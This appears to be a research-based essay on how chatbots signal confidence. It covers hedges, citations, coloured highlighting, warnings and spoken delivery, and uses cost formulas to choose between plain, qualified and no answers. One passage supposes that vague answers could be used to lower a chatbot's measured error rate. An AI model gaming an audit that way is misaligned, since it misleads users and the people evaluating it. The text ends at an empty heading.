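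Trusting people who sound confident works only if their confidence is in proportion to what they know and they want the same outcome as the listener. A used-car dealer's confidence reassures few buyers, for example, because the dealer's interests differ from theirs.

Speakers who sound too sure also risk their reputation. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), Vullioud, Clément and colleagues gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once the advice proved wrong, they trusted the unconfident one more. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney report a similar reversal for witnesses who make a mistake in their testimony. They conclude that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn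 how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

### What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

All of these experiments used human speakers, so applying their results to chatbots is a plausible inference, not a tested finding. Several of the conditions that make confidence informative among people are weaker or missing with chatbots.

The tests of faithfulness showed that a chatbot's tone often doesn't match its internal confidence. Preference training also serves the reader only partly, because it rewards answers that raters liked when they read them, while the passenger wants an answer that will still be right on Sunday.

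The penalty for misplaced confidence is also weaker, because readers have to discover an error before they can hold it against the chatbot. Oumi found that Google's AI Overviews were right 91% of the time on trivia questions. At that rate, a reader who carefully checks ten answers has a 39% chance of finding no errors ($0.91^{10}$), and most people check far fewer.

People tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know. In the two experiments in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, other people's confidence influenced participants most when they had little confidence themselves. If the same holds for chatbots, tone has the most influence on the readers who are least able to spot a mistake.

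### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of tone measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how willing a reader is to depend on the system. Agreement is how often the reader's final answer matches the system's, and accuracy is how often the reader's final answer is right.

For yes-or-no questions, agreement and accuracy have a simple relationship. If the system is right with probability $a$, and readers agree with a share $g_R$ of its right answers and a share $g_W$ of its wrong ones, then

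$$\text{reader's accuracy} = a\,g_R + (1-a)(1-g_W)$$

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a warning lowers readers' agreement with it by 10 percentage points whether its answer is right or wrong. Readers lose 9 points of accuracy on the right answers and gain 1 point on the wrong ones, so the warning lowers their overall accuracy by 8 points. If the chatbot were right half the time, the same warning would not change their overall accuracy.

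Lower trust therefore helps only if it mainly reduces agreement with wrong answers. For the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, agreement with wrong answers has to fall more than nine times as much as agreement with right ones.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured all three outcomes with a fictional AI search engine. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source. The system's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

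The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw no AI answers, and another saw AI answers without hedges. In the third group, half of the answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the fourth, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

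The table gives their estimated averages. Without AI answers, "agreement" means that participants happened to reach the same answer as the system.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
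| Accuracy where the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to depend on it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Confidence in the system's answers also fell, from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but none was significant.

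The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

Hedging reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. Participants agreed with 67% of the wrong answers when they were plain and with 52% in the first-person group, while people who saw no AI answers reached the same wrong conclusion 35% of the time. The hedges therefore removed just under half of the excess. (Kim and colleagues describe the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory.)

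Within each hedged group, the researchers also compared answers with and without a hedge. When the system was right, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from about 92% to 89%, and an impersonal one lowered it from 95% to 83%. When the system was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52%, and an impersonal one raised it from 33% to 48%. Both kinds of hedge lowered accuracy on right answers by less than they raised it on wrong ones.

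First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with the answers that had none. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that saw only plain answers. The impersonal group showed no such difference.

The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check, since they were random and couldn't have singled out the wrong answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more, because people would check those answers more often.

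The system was also unusually inaccurate, so people lost little by doubting it. Putting the table's figures into the formula gives a rough estimate that, with plain answers, the system would have to be right more than 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it, compared with about 58% with first-person hedges. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate system in the same way.

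### When hedging costs trust

First-person hedges made people less willing to depend on the system, but hardly changed how they rated its competence and honesty. Those ratings averaged 3.86 on a five-point scale for hedged answers and 3.90 for plain ones. One participant complained that the system was too non-committal to trust.

That reaction was fair, because the hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers. It doesn't show that well-placed hedges would also put people off. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

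Participants also interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. In the impersonal group, 51.5% attributed the doubt to a hard question or to conflicting or unreliable information, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. The first-person group more often attributed it to the system's limits (20.7% compared with 7.4%). In the ferry case, the doubt comes from two pages that disagree, so these results favour describing the conflict over saying "I'm not sure".

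A few participants thought the system was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human. Someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to check the answer.

### How little of the model's uncertainty reaches readers

In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's prose conveys its internal confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, and overestimated how often the models were right.

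The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the models' range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. The same readers would probably overestimate a chatbot less on everyday questions, where it makes fewer mistakes.

The longer explanations that made people more confident had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest answers, at about nine words, contained only the hedge and the answer. People's AUROC was 0.54 for the long answers and 0.57 for the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers process explanations shallowly and take length as a sign of quality. A search chatbot that adds three paragraphs about the harbour to "The 18:40 runs on Sundays" could make the passenger surer of the sailing without adding any evidence for it.

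Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". To simulate a chatbot that matches its wording to its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements where the two happened to agree. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overruled GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic weren't significantly better at judging the model's answers.

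In the medical study, by contrast, people could look things up, and hedging made them more accurate. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a hedge improves a decision only if the reader can act on it, as the ferry passenger can by calling the operator.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it's wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, while three others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

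Overall, accuracy was about the same with an explanation (74%) as with passages (73%), and both were higher than with the claim alone (59%). Reading an explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for passages. But the results differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and claims that it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
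|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly help, although people took 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read them. Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right, and it was no better than showing the passages alone.

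ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. On these figures, explanations give higher accuracy than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations look better on average, but it wouldn't help the people misled by its remaining errors. The threshold is approximate because each condition had 16 participants, who each saw only a few wrong explanations.

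Many participants said they trusted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Among those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 41% did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. The explanations came from GPT-3.5. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often and should make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

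People who read only an explanation were less confident in their judgements than people who read passages, whether or not those judgements were right. But they still accepted most of the wrong explanations, which a survey of trust alone could have missed.

### Hedges in different languages

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people rely heavily on a model's answers whether its confidence is explicit or only implied. Like most of this research, it studied English speakers in the United States. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

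In the study's first step, models answered multiple-choice questions with a phrase that expressed certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's phrases broadly followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% were weak, like "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. Of the strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

The researchers then gave bilingual participants hard geography questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. This isolated the effect of tone, because participants had no answer to judge.

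Participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, and Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out the effect of the extra hedging in Japanese. Hedges may carry less information in Japanese because they are so common. A chatbot that translates "probably isn't running" word for word could therefore leave a passenger reading Japanese more confident than one reading English, so a developer would need to test hedges separately in each language.

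Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so "The 18:40 runs on Sundays" may be more persuasive than "The 18:40 definitely runs on Sundays". If so, removing words like "definitely" would do little to reduce overreliance.

In 2025 research, people trusted a system more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, so hedging doesn't always lower trust. It is harder to judge from such experiments how these reactions change over months of use. Kim and colleagues tested people in a single session and note that repeated use might change their behaviour. Readers might learn which hedges to take seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

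### Spoken answers

A spoken answer also conveys confidence through the voice. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* reviews evidence that listeners use a speaker's voice to judge how confident they are, and may then infer their intelligence, expertise and knowledge. That evidence comes from human speakers. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect with voice assistants, but its size could be quite different.

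A speaker's voice may also matter less than it seems to. Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to make better decisions face to face than by instant messaging, which removes tone of voice and facial expression. The confidence heuristic worked about equally well in both, which suggests that people convey confidence mainly through their words. This result, too, comes from conversations between people.

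A humanlike voice could add to the problem. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on systems that seemed more human. In the medical study, first-person hedges didn't make the system seem more human, but its answers were written rather than spoken.

For a voice assistant, the main risk is that the delivery won't match the words. If the speech software receives only the text of the ferry answer, without the 69% estimate, it may read "probably isn't running" as briskly as a confirmed departure time. If listeners respond to the delivery, the hedge will have less effect. Making the voice hesitate over every answer would be no better than a general warning.

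A developer could test this by recording the same answers in an assured voice and a hesitant one, then measuring how often listeners agree with the right answers and how often they agree with the wrong ones. A survey of how much people trust the voice wouldn't be enough, because people might trust only the right answers less.

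## Citations, coloured highlighting and warnings

A search chatbot's answer usually comes with links, sometimes with coloured text, and often with a notice that AI can make mistakes. These additions change how certain the answer seems without changing its wording. For example, "The 18:40 ferry runs on Sundays" seems more reliable next to a link to the ferry operator and less reliable on an orange background. Whether readers should trust the answer more or less because of a link or colour depends on how the product decides where to put them, which few readers know.

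### How links affect trust

A link may lead to the page the model used to write the sentence, or to a matching page that software found afterwards. Readers tend to assume that the page backs the sentence, but often it doesn't, as the audits of Google's AI Overviews found.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how links and other additions change trust. They preregistered their design and analysis and recruited 4,927 adults in the United States. Each participant read nine answers that Google's AI search had produced in January 2024, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, but some groups also saw links, colours or other features. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the trust score was the average of the five ratings.

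| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, against none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting, against none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how the AI search works, against none | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| One faulty link, against all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Orange highlighting only, against orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
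| Few users "found this helpful", against many | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Links have a small effect on trust. Individual trust scores in the group with links typically varied by about 1.2 points, even after the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, and links moved the average by less than a tenth of that.

Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their experiment tested a narrower claim, because each faulty answer had only one bad link. That link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. People with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, so most of them probably never opened the bad link and couldn't have noticed the fault.

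In one answer about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI search included policies for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and linked to an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer too, although the linked article could have exposed the mistake.

The study measured only trust, so it can't show whether the rise came mainly from correct answers.

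### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers without using the citations. Software then searched Google for pages that matched each answer and added zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software instead used citations from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

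Answers with one citation averaged 8.10 and answers with five averaged 8.17, against 7.73 for answers with none. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 less:

$$0.394 - 0.268 = 0.126$$

The paper reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but its estimate of the effect is weak evidence for this. Given the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the estimate's standard error is roughly 0.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The analysis also treated each participant's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

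The layout gives a better reason to believe the claim. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. In the other answers, random and relevant citations looked the same. If citations raised trust in those answers, random ones must have raised it too.

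The same fact makes the 0.27-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. If only checked answers could lose trust, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points to lower the overall average that much. Yet checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only slightly below answers with no citations. Much of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

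### Whether checking a link lowers trust

Participants in the citation study trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. They chose when to check, and may have done so because they already doubted the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that they lost trust because they found a poor source. Ding and colleagues began with a theory that treats checking as a sign of distrust.

The results don't settle whether checking citations lowered trust or low trust led people to check. Trust did not fall on the questions that followed a check, even when the citation was random. That counts against a lasting loss of trust in the chatbot, but a bad citation could still have lowered trust in the answer it accompanied. "Checking" also meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, so it doesn't show that anyone read the cited page.

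In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), who also ran the earlier medical study of hedges, asked people to rate how well an AI system had justified each answer, on a seven-point scale. When the answer was right, people who had clicked a source gave an average rating of 5.04, against 5.29 for those who had not. When it was wrong, the averages were 4.08 and 4.87. The larger gap for wrong answers is a hint that reading the sources matters.

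The sources may have exposed some errors, which would explain the bigger gap for wrong answers. The gap would also appear if poor justifications had prompted people to click. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a random half of participants to open a link before rating the answer.

### When links help people choose the right answer

The same experiment also measured accuracy, which makes it more useful than the trust surveys. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real pages and mostly relevant.

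| What accompanied the AI's answer | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources raised accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. Adding them to an explanation, which is closest to what search chatbots do, raised accuracy by 1.7 points when the AI was right and 5.9 points when it was wrong, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers. People caught the most errors when they saw sources without an explanation, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes clicking on the sources seem unnecessary.

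That doesn't mean explanations should be removed. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of answers right with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways. Questions took an average of 2.1 minutes with clicking and 1.1 minutes without.

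Twenty-nine participants also said they had overruled the AI when it gave no sources, and one called the lack of links a red flag. A missing link is a reasonable warning if the system shows links whenever it finds support, but users lose that warning if the software adds a link to a loosely matching page to every answer.

### What a colour can mean

Coloured highlighting can mark the doubtful part of an answer, which a general warning can't do. The meaning of the highlighting depends on what the system measures.

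One option is to colour text by token probability. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) coloured a measurement red if GPT-3 had given its digits a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. Like other uses of token probability, this misses an error if the model copies it from an outdated page and gives it a high probability. In the ferry answer, "18:40" would almost certainly be green because the model is copying it from the timetable.

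Another option is to compare the finished answer with the web. Google introduced colour coding in its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, to mark statements that web pages support or contradict. Li and Aral imitated it by hand, telling participants that green meant Google Search had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

Neither colour shows whether a statement is true. "The 18:40 runs on Sundays" could turn green because the sailing appears on both the operator's page and a blog, even though the blog copied the operator's page. Orange can mean either that the search found a contradiction or that it found nothing, and these call for different responses. The passenger should take a report of a suspension seriously, but an obscure, correct sailing time may turn orange only because no second page confirms it.

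Readers may well take a green sentence as verified. A label such as "similar text found on two pages" would be less attractive but more accurate.

### Better decisions with colour

Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether colour helps people make decisions. Participants played the owner of a delivery business and chose between two cars. The better one had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer.

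In a first experiment without coloured highlighting, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. On the fifth, accuracy was 93% with the search engine but 47% with the AI, which tended to understate a Toyota's cargo space by giving the figure with the rear seats up. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the AI group seems not to have noticed the errors.

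In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool with no coloured highlighting, with red only, or with red and green. On the hard comparison, 26% chose correctly without colour, 53% with red and 58% with both colours. Each group had only about 40 people, so the gain from two colours over none could plausibly be from 10 to 50 percentage points, but even 10 would be worthwhile.

The improvement came from people who searched again. Among those who first searched for the whole comparison at once, 2 of 19 made a meaningful follow-up search on the hard comparison without colour, and 15 of 31 did with colour. On the easy comparison before it, 5 of 24 did with colour. The colours therefore prompted extra searches mainly where they were needed.

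The experiment favoured the coloured highlighting in two ways. The researchers supplied the AI with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. The answer to that query was therefore likely to be wrong and marked in red, and a second search would usually correct it. A real chatbot may highlight a wrong answer in green, and it may repeat the error when the user asks again.

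The experiment is good evidence that people will act on a colour that usually marks the errors, but it doesn't show that token probabilities can be used to mark them that well. The researchers cite earlier work on programming in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting by token probability. They also found schemes with more than two colours less effective.

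### Why colour lowered trust in the larger study

The two studies of colour measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Colour improved decisions in one study and lowered trust in the other.

| | Li and Aral | Spatharioti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate answers on public affairs | Choose the better of two cars |
| What was coloured | Whole statements | Measurements |
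| Basis for the colour | The researchers' own web checks | GPT-3's token probabilities |
| Obvious way to follow up | None on the page | Search again |
| Main outcome | Trust and willingness to share | Whether the choice was right |

Lower trust was not necessarily a bad result, because Li and Aral used orange to mark claims that conflicted with evidence they had found online. The highlighted answers also had no links, so readers had nothing to click if they wanted to investigate an orange sentence. People who saw highlighted answers spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain ones.

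The paper's abstract goes further and says that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence. The design can't support that, because no group saw green alone. The reported effects also suggest that the two-colour version made little difference. If $x$ is its effect on trust, and $s$ is the share of highlighted answers that had orange only, then

$$x - 0.338\,s = -0.157$$

In the group with links, three of the seven answers compared had a faulty link. If a similar share of answers had only orange highlighting, $x$ is about −0.01. Even if only a third did, $x$ is about −0.04. The fall in trust therefore seems to come almost entirely from answers that showed doubts and no reassurance.

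The car experiment fits this pattern. Average reliability ratings were 4.1 out of 5 without colour, 4.0 with red and green, and 3.8 with red only. Neither difference from plain text was statistically significant. With red and green, the rating hardly changed, but the share of correct choices on the hard comparison more than doubled. A company that measured only trust might therefore reject a feature that helped its users or keep a feature that didn't help them.

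### Ratings and general explanations

Li and Aral tested some additions that contained no information about the particular answer. One was a line giving the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The researchers picked the number at random, from either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35%. Low numbers reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of links.

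Real ratings would give some information, but they would mostly measure whether people liked the answer. If most users had asked about the 18:40 in July, a high score would be weak evidence that the answer holds in January.

Another group first read an explanation of Google's AI search. It mentioned errors and bias, but also said that checking answers against good web pages reduced both. On average, the explanation didn't change trust, but it significantly raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. A general account of a system's limits can therefore reassure the people who know least about it. The text was not purely a warning, so the result doesn't show that warnings fail.

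### Warnings that appear on every answer

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" may make someone generally more careful, but it can't help them decide which answer to doubt. A warning multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the factor

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{warning} \mid \text{right})}$$

If the warning appears on every answer, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same.

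Suppose instead that a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and its warning appears on 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The warning is then 4 times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. Answers with the warning have a 31% chance of being wrong, and answers without it have a 5% chance. Even with this fairly crude warning, the passenger would know when to make a phone call.

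A warning on every health answer distinguishes medical questions from trivia, where mistakes usually matter less, but not good medical answers from bad ones. Its main use is to remind people that the stakes are high and that a doctor may know something the search didn't find.

A warning can only help if people see it. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* describes a Guardian investigation into where Google puts the health warnings in its AI Overviews. No warning appeared with the medical advice that users saw first. If they clicked "Show more", they got more advice, and the warning appeared below it in smaller, lighter type. Google says that AI Overviews tell people when they should seek expert advice or verify the information.

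Google's claim and the Guardian's finding can both be true, since a warning at the bottom of a hidden section still exists. But the people most likely to need it accept the first few lines and stop reading, so they never see it. Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the Guardian, as quoted by MIT News, that warnings interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically. This is plausible for a prominent warning that people rarely see, but they may soon stop noticing one that appears with every medical answer.

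Google has also withdrawn its summaries entirely for two searches about normal liver test results, after the Guardian found some of the feature's health information misleading (Gizmodo, *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026).

### What a useful link would show

Most readers don't open links, so the useful evidence has to be visible without a click. For the ferry, the chatbot could print the relevant lines under its answer:

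> **Ferry operator's timetable (no date on the page):** "18:40, Saturdays and Sundays"
>
> **Local paper (9 January):** "The operator has suspended its winter sailings."

The passenger can now see that the sources conflict and which one is recent. The first line also shows that the operator's page has no date, which an ordinary link with an official-looking address would hide. The date given should be when the source last confirmed the information, because the date when the chatbot fetched the page would make an old timetable look new.

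The software should copy these passages directly from the pages, since a model that misread the timetable could also misquote it. If no passage supports a sentence, the sentence should have no link. If the blog appears at all, it should appear as a copy of the timetable.

Spatharioti and colleagues point out that ordinary search results already do part of this, because they show several sources side by side and let people see where those sources conflict. Links and colours could also work together. In the car experiment, people who saw confidence colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, which they could have used to check the parts of the answer that the colours marked.

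Extra text alone may not be enough, since the ten Wikipedia passages in the study by Si and colleagues did not reliably protect readers from wrong explanations. One or two dated lines next to the claim would be much easier to use, but none of these experiments tested that format. Researchers could also test Kim and colleagues' suggestion to put the sources above the explanation, so that people see the evidence before the fluent account of it.

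## Choosing between a plain answer, a qualified answer and no answer

Dated quotations beside an answer help the readers who look at them, but the chatbot still has to choose whether to state the answer plainly, qualify it or decline to give one. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the reader can check. A calculation with invented values shows how to weigh these factors.

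### What each kind of answer costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right and $L$ the loss to a reader who acts on a wrong one. Checking a qualified answer costs $k$, and a share $m$ of readers don't check. Getting no answer costs $s$, because the reader has to look elsewhere or go without. The expected costs are

$$\text{plain} = (1-p)L, \qquad \text{qualified} = k + m(1-p)L, \qquad \text{none} = s$$

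A plain answer exposes every reader to the error. A qualified answer exposes only those who don't check, but it costs $k$ even when it is right. It is better than no answer when

$$1-p < \frac{s-k}{mL}$$

and a plain answer is better than a qualified one when

$$1-p < \frac{k}{(1-m)L}$$

With $L=100$, $k=2$, $m=0.3$ and $s=12$, the two fractions are 10/30 and 2/70, so the chatbot should abstain when $p$ is below about 0.67, qualify its answer up to about 0.97, and answer plainly above that. If the loss from a mistake is only 20, the first fraction is greater than 1, so the chatbot should never abstain, and it should answer plainly when $p$ is above about 0.86.

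| Chance of being right | Plain, $L=100$ | Qualified, $L=100$ | Plain, $L=20$ | Qualified, $L=20$ | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 69% | 31 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 99% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 12 |

When a chatbot is 90% confident in an answer, it needs to qualify the answer if a mistake would do 100 units of harm, but not if it would do 20. So it can't choose the right tone from its confidence alone.

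Qualified answers are worth giving only if $k < (1-m)s$. If checking takes more effort than that, the choice is between a plain answer and none, with the cut-off at $p = 1 - s/L$. Kalai and colleagues propose an exam that has a penalty for wrong answers and offers only those two options.

### How far to trust the calculation

The formulas assume that a check always reveals the truth and that readers who don't check always follow the answer. They also average the cost of checking over all readers, so if 70% check, an average cost of 2 means about 2.9 per check.

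How much a passenger loses by getting no answer depends on how the chatbot declines. "I can't tell, but the operator's office can" tells the passenger where to go next, while "I can't answer that" leaves them to start again. If the referral lowers $s$ from 12 to 5, the chatbot should decline more often, abstaining below 0.90 instead of 0.67.

Wrong answers about the same subject can also lead to different losses. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that Copilot misleadingly told travellers they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Someone who books a replacement on that basis could lose hundreds of pounds. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, which is wrong for UK residents. Someone who believes this would buy a policy they might have wanted anyway.

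The most dangerous assumption is that $p$, the estimated chance that the answer is right, is accurate. In the example of the three-year-old timetable, repeated runs agreed 98% of the time on an answer that had only a 51% chance of being right. A chatbot that used this agreement rate as $p$ would calculate an expected loss of 2 and answer plainly. The actual expected loss is 49, four times the loss from giving no answer.

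### A passenger about to leave for the last ferry

With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the 18:40 has a 31% chance of running this Sunday. If it is the last ferry, a wrong "yes" could strand the passenger overnight, a loss of 100, while a wrong "no" would make them take an earlier boat unnecessarily, a loss of 20.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Plain | Qualified | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
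| "Yes, it runs" | 31% | 69 | 22.7 | 12 |
| "No, it doesn't run" | 69% | 6.2 | 3.9 | 12 |

The qualified "no" has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty for a wrong "no" were also 100, the qualified "no" would have an expected penalty of 11.3, and declining to answer would be almost as good.

These figures suit a passenger who can still call the operator. If the passenger is about to leave and the office has closed, nobody can check ($m=1$ and $k=0$), and the formula gives a qualified answer the same cost as a plain one. In practice a hedge can still help by changing the passenger's plans. Let $q$ be the chance that the 18:40 isn't running. Relying on it risks a loss of 100, while taking an earlier boat wastes 20 if the 18:40 does run. The earlier boat is the better choice when

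$$100\,q > 20\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

So even if the 18:40 had a 75% chance of running, the passenger should take the earlier boat.

This case also shows why a chatbot shouldn't choose its answer by penalty alone. If the ferry has a 75% chance of running, a qualified "no" would have a penalty of 6.5 and a qualified "yes" 9.5, so the formula would favour the answer that is probably false. The chatbot should keep the claim and the advice separate: "The 18:40 probably runs, but take an earlier ferry if you can't risk a night away."

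### What too much hedging costs

The formula leaves out readers who reject a right answer because it is hedged. Its penalty of only 2 per hedged answer may tempt a developer to hedge everything. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 95% to 83% on questions the system had answered correctly. Suppose a hedge makes 12% of readers drop a right answer and incur the penalty for having no answer. With $L=100$, the threshold for a plain answer then falls from 0.97 to about 0.95.

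Readers may also start to ignore frequent hedges, because most of the answers that the rule qualifies are right. At $p=0.9$, nine checks in ten find nothing wrong, so a reader could reasonably stop checking. The table shows how the cut-offs change as fewer readers check, with the other costs unchanged.

| Share of readers who don't check | Abstain below | Answer plainly above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
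| 66% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 83% or more | 0.88 | 0.88 |

As fewer readers check answers, the range in which a hedge is worthwhile shrinks to nothing. The 66% is plausible, since participants in the same medical experiment reported doing their own search for only 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge. A hedge that mentions a winter suspension might work better.

Vague answers cause a different problem, which is that nobody can show they are wrong. "Ferry times may vary in winter" is true whether or not the 18:40 runs. An auditor who counts false statements would find no error in it, so a developer could lower a chatbot's measured error rate by making its answers vaguer. "The 18:40 probably isn't running" can be tested, though only over many answers. If the ferries turn out to run half the time across a hundred such answers, the chatbot was wrong to say "probably".

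### The case for plain answers

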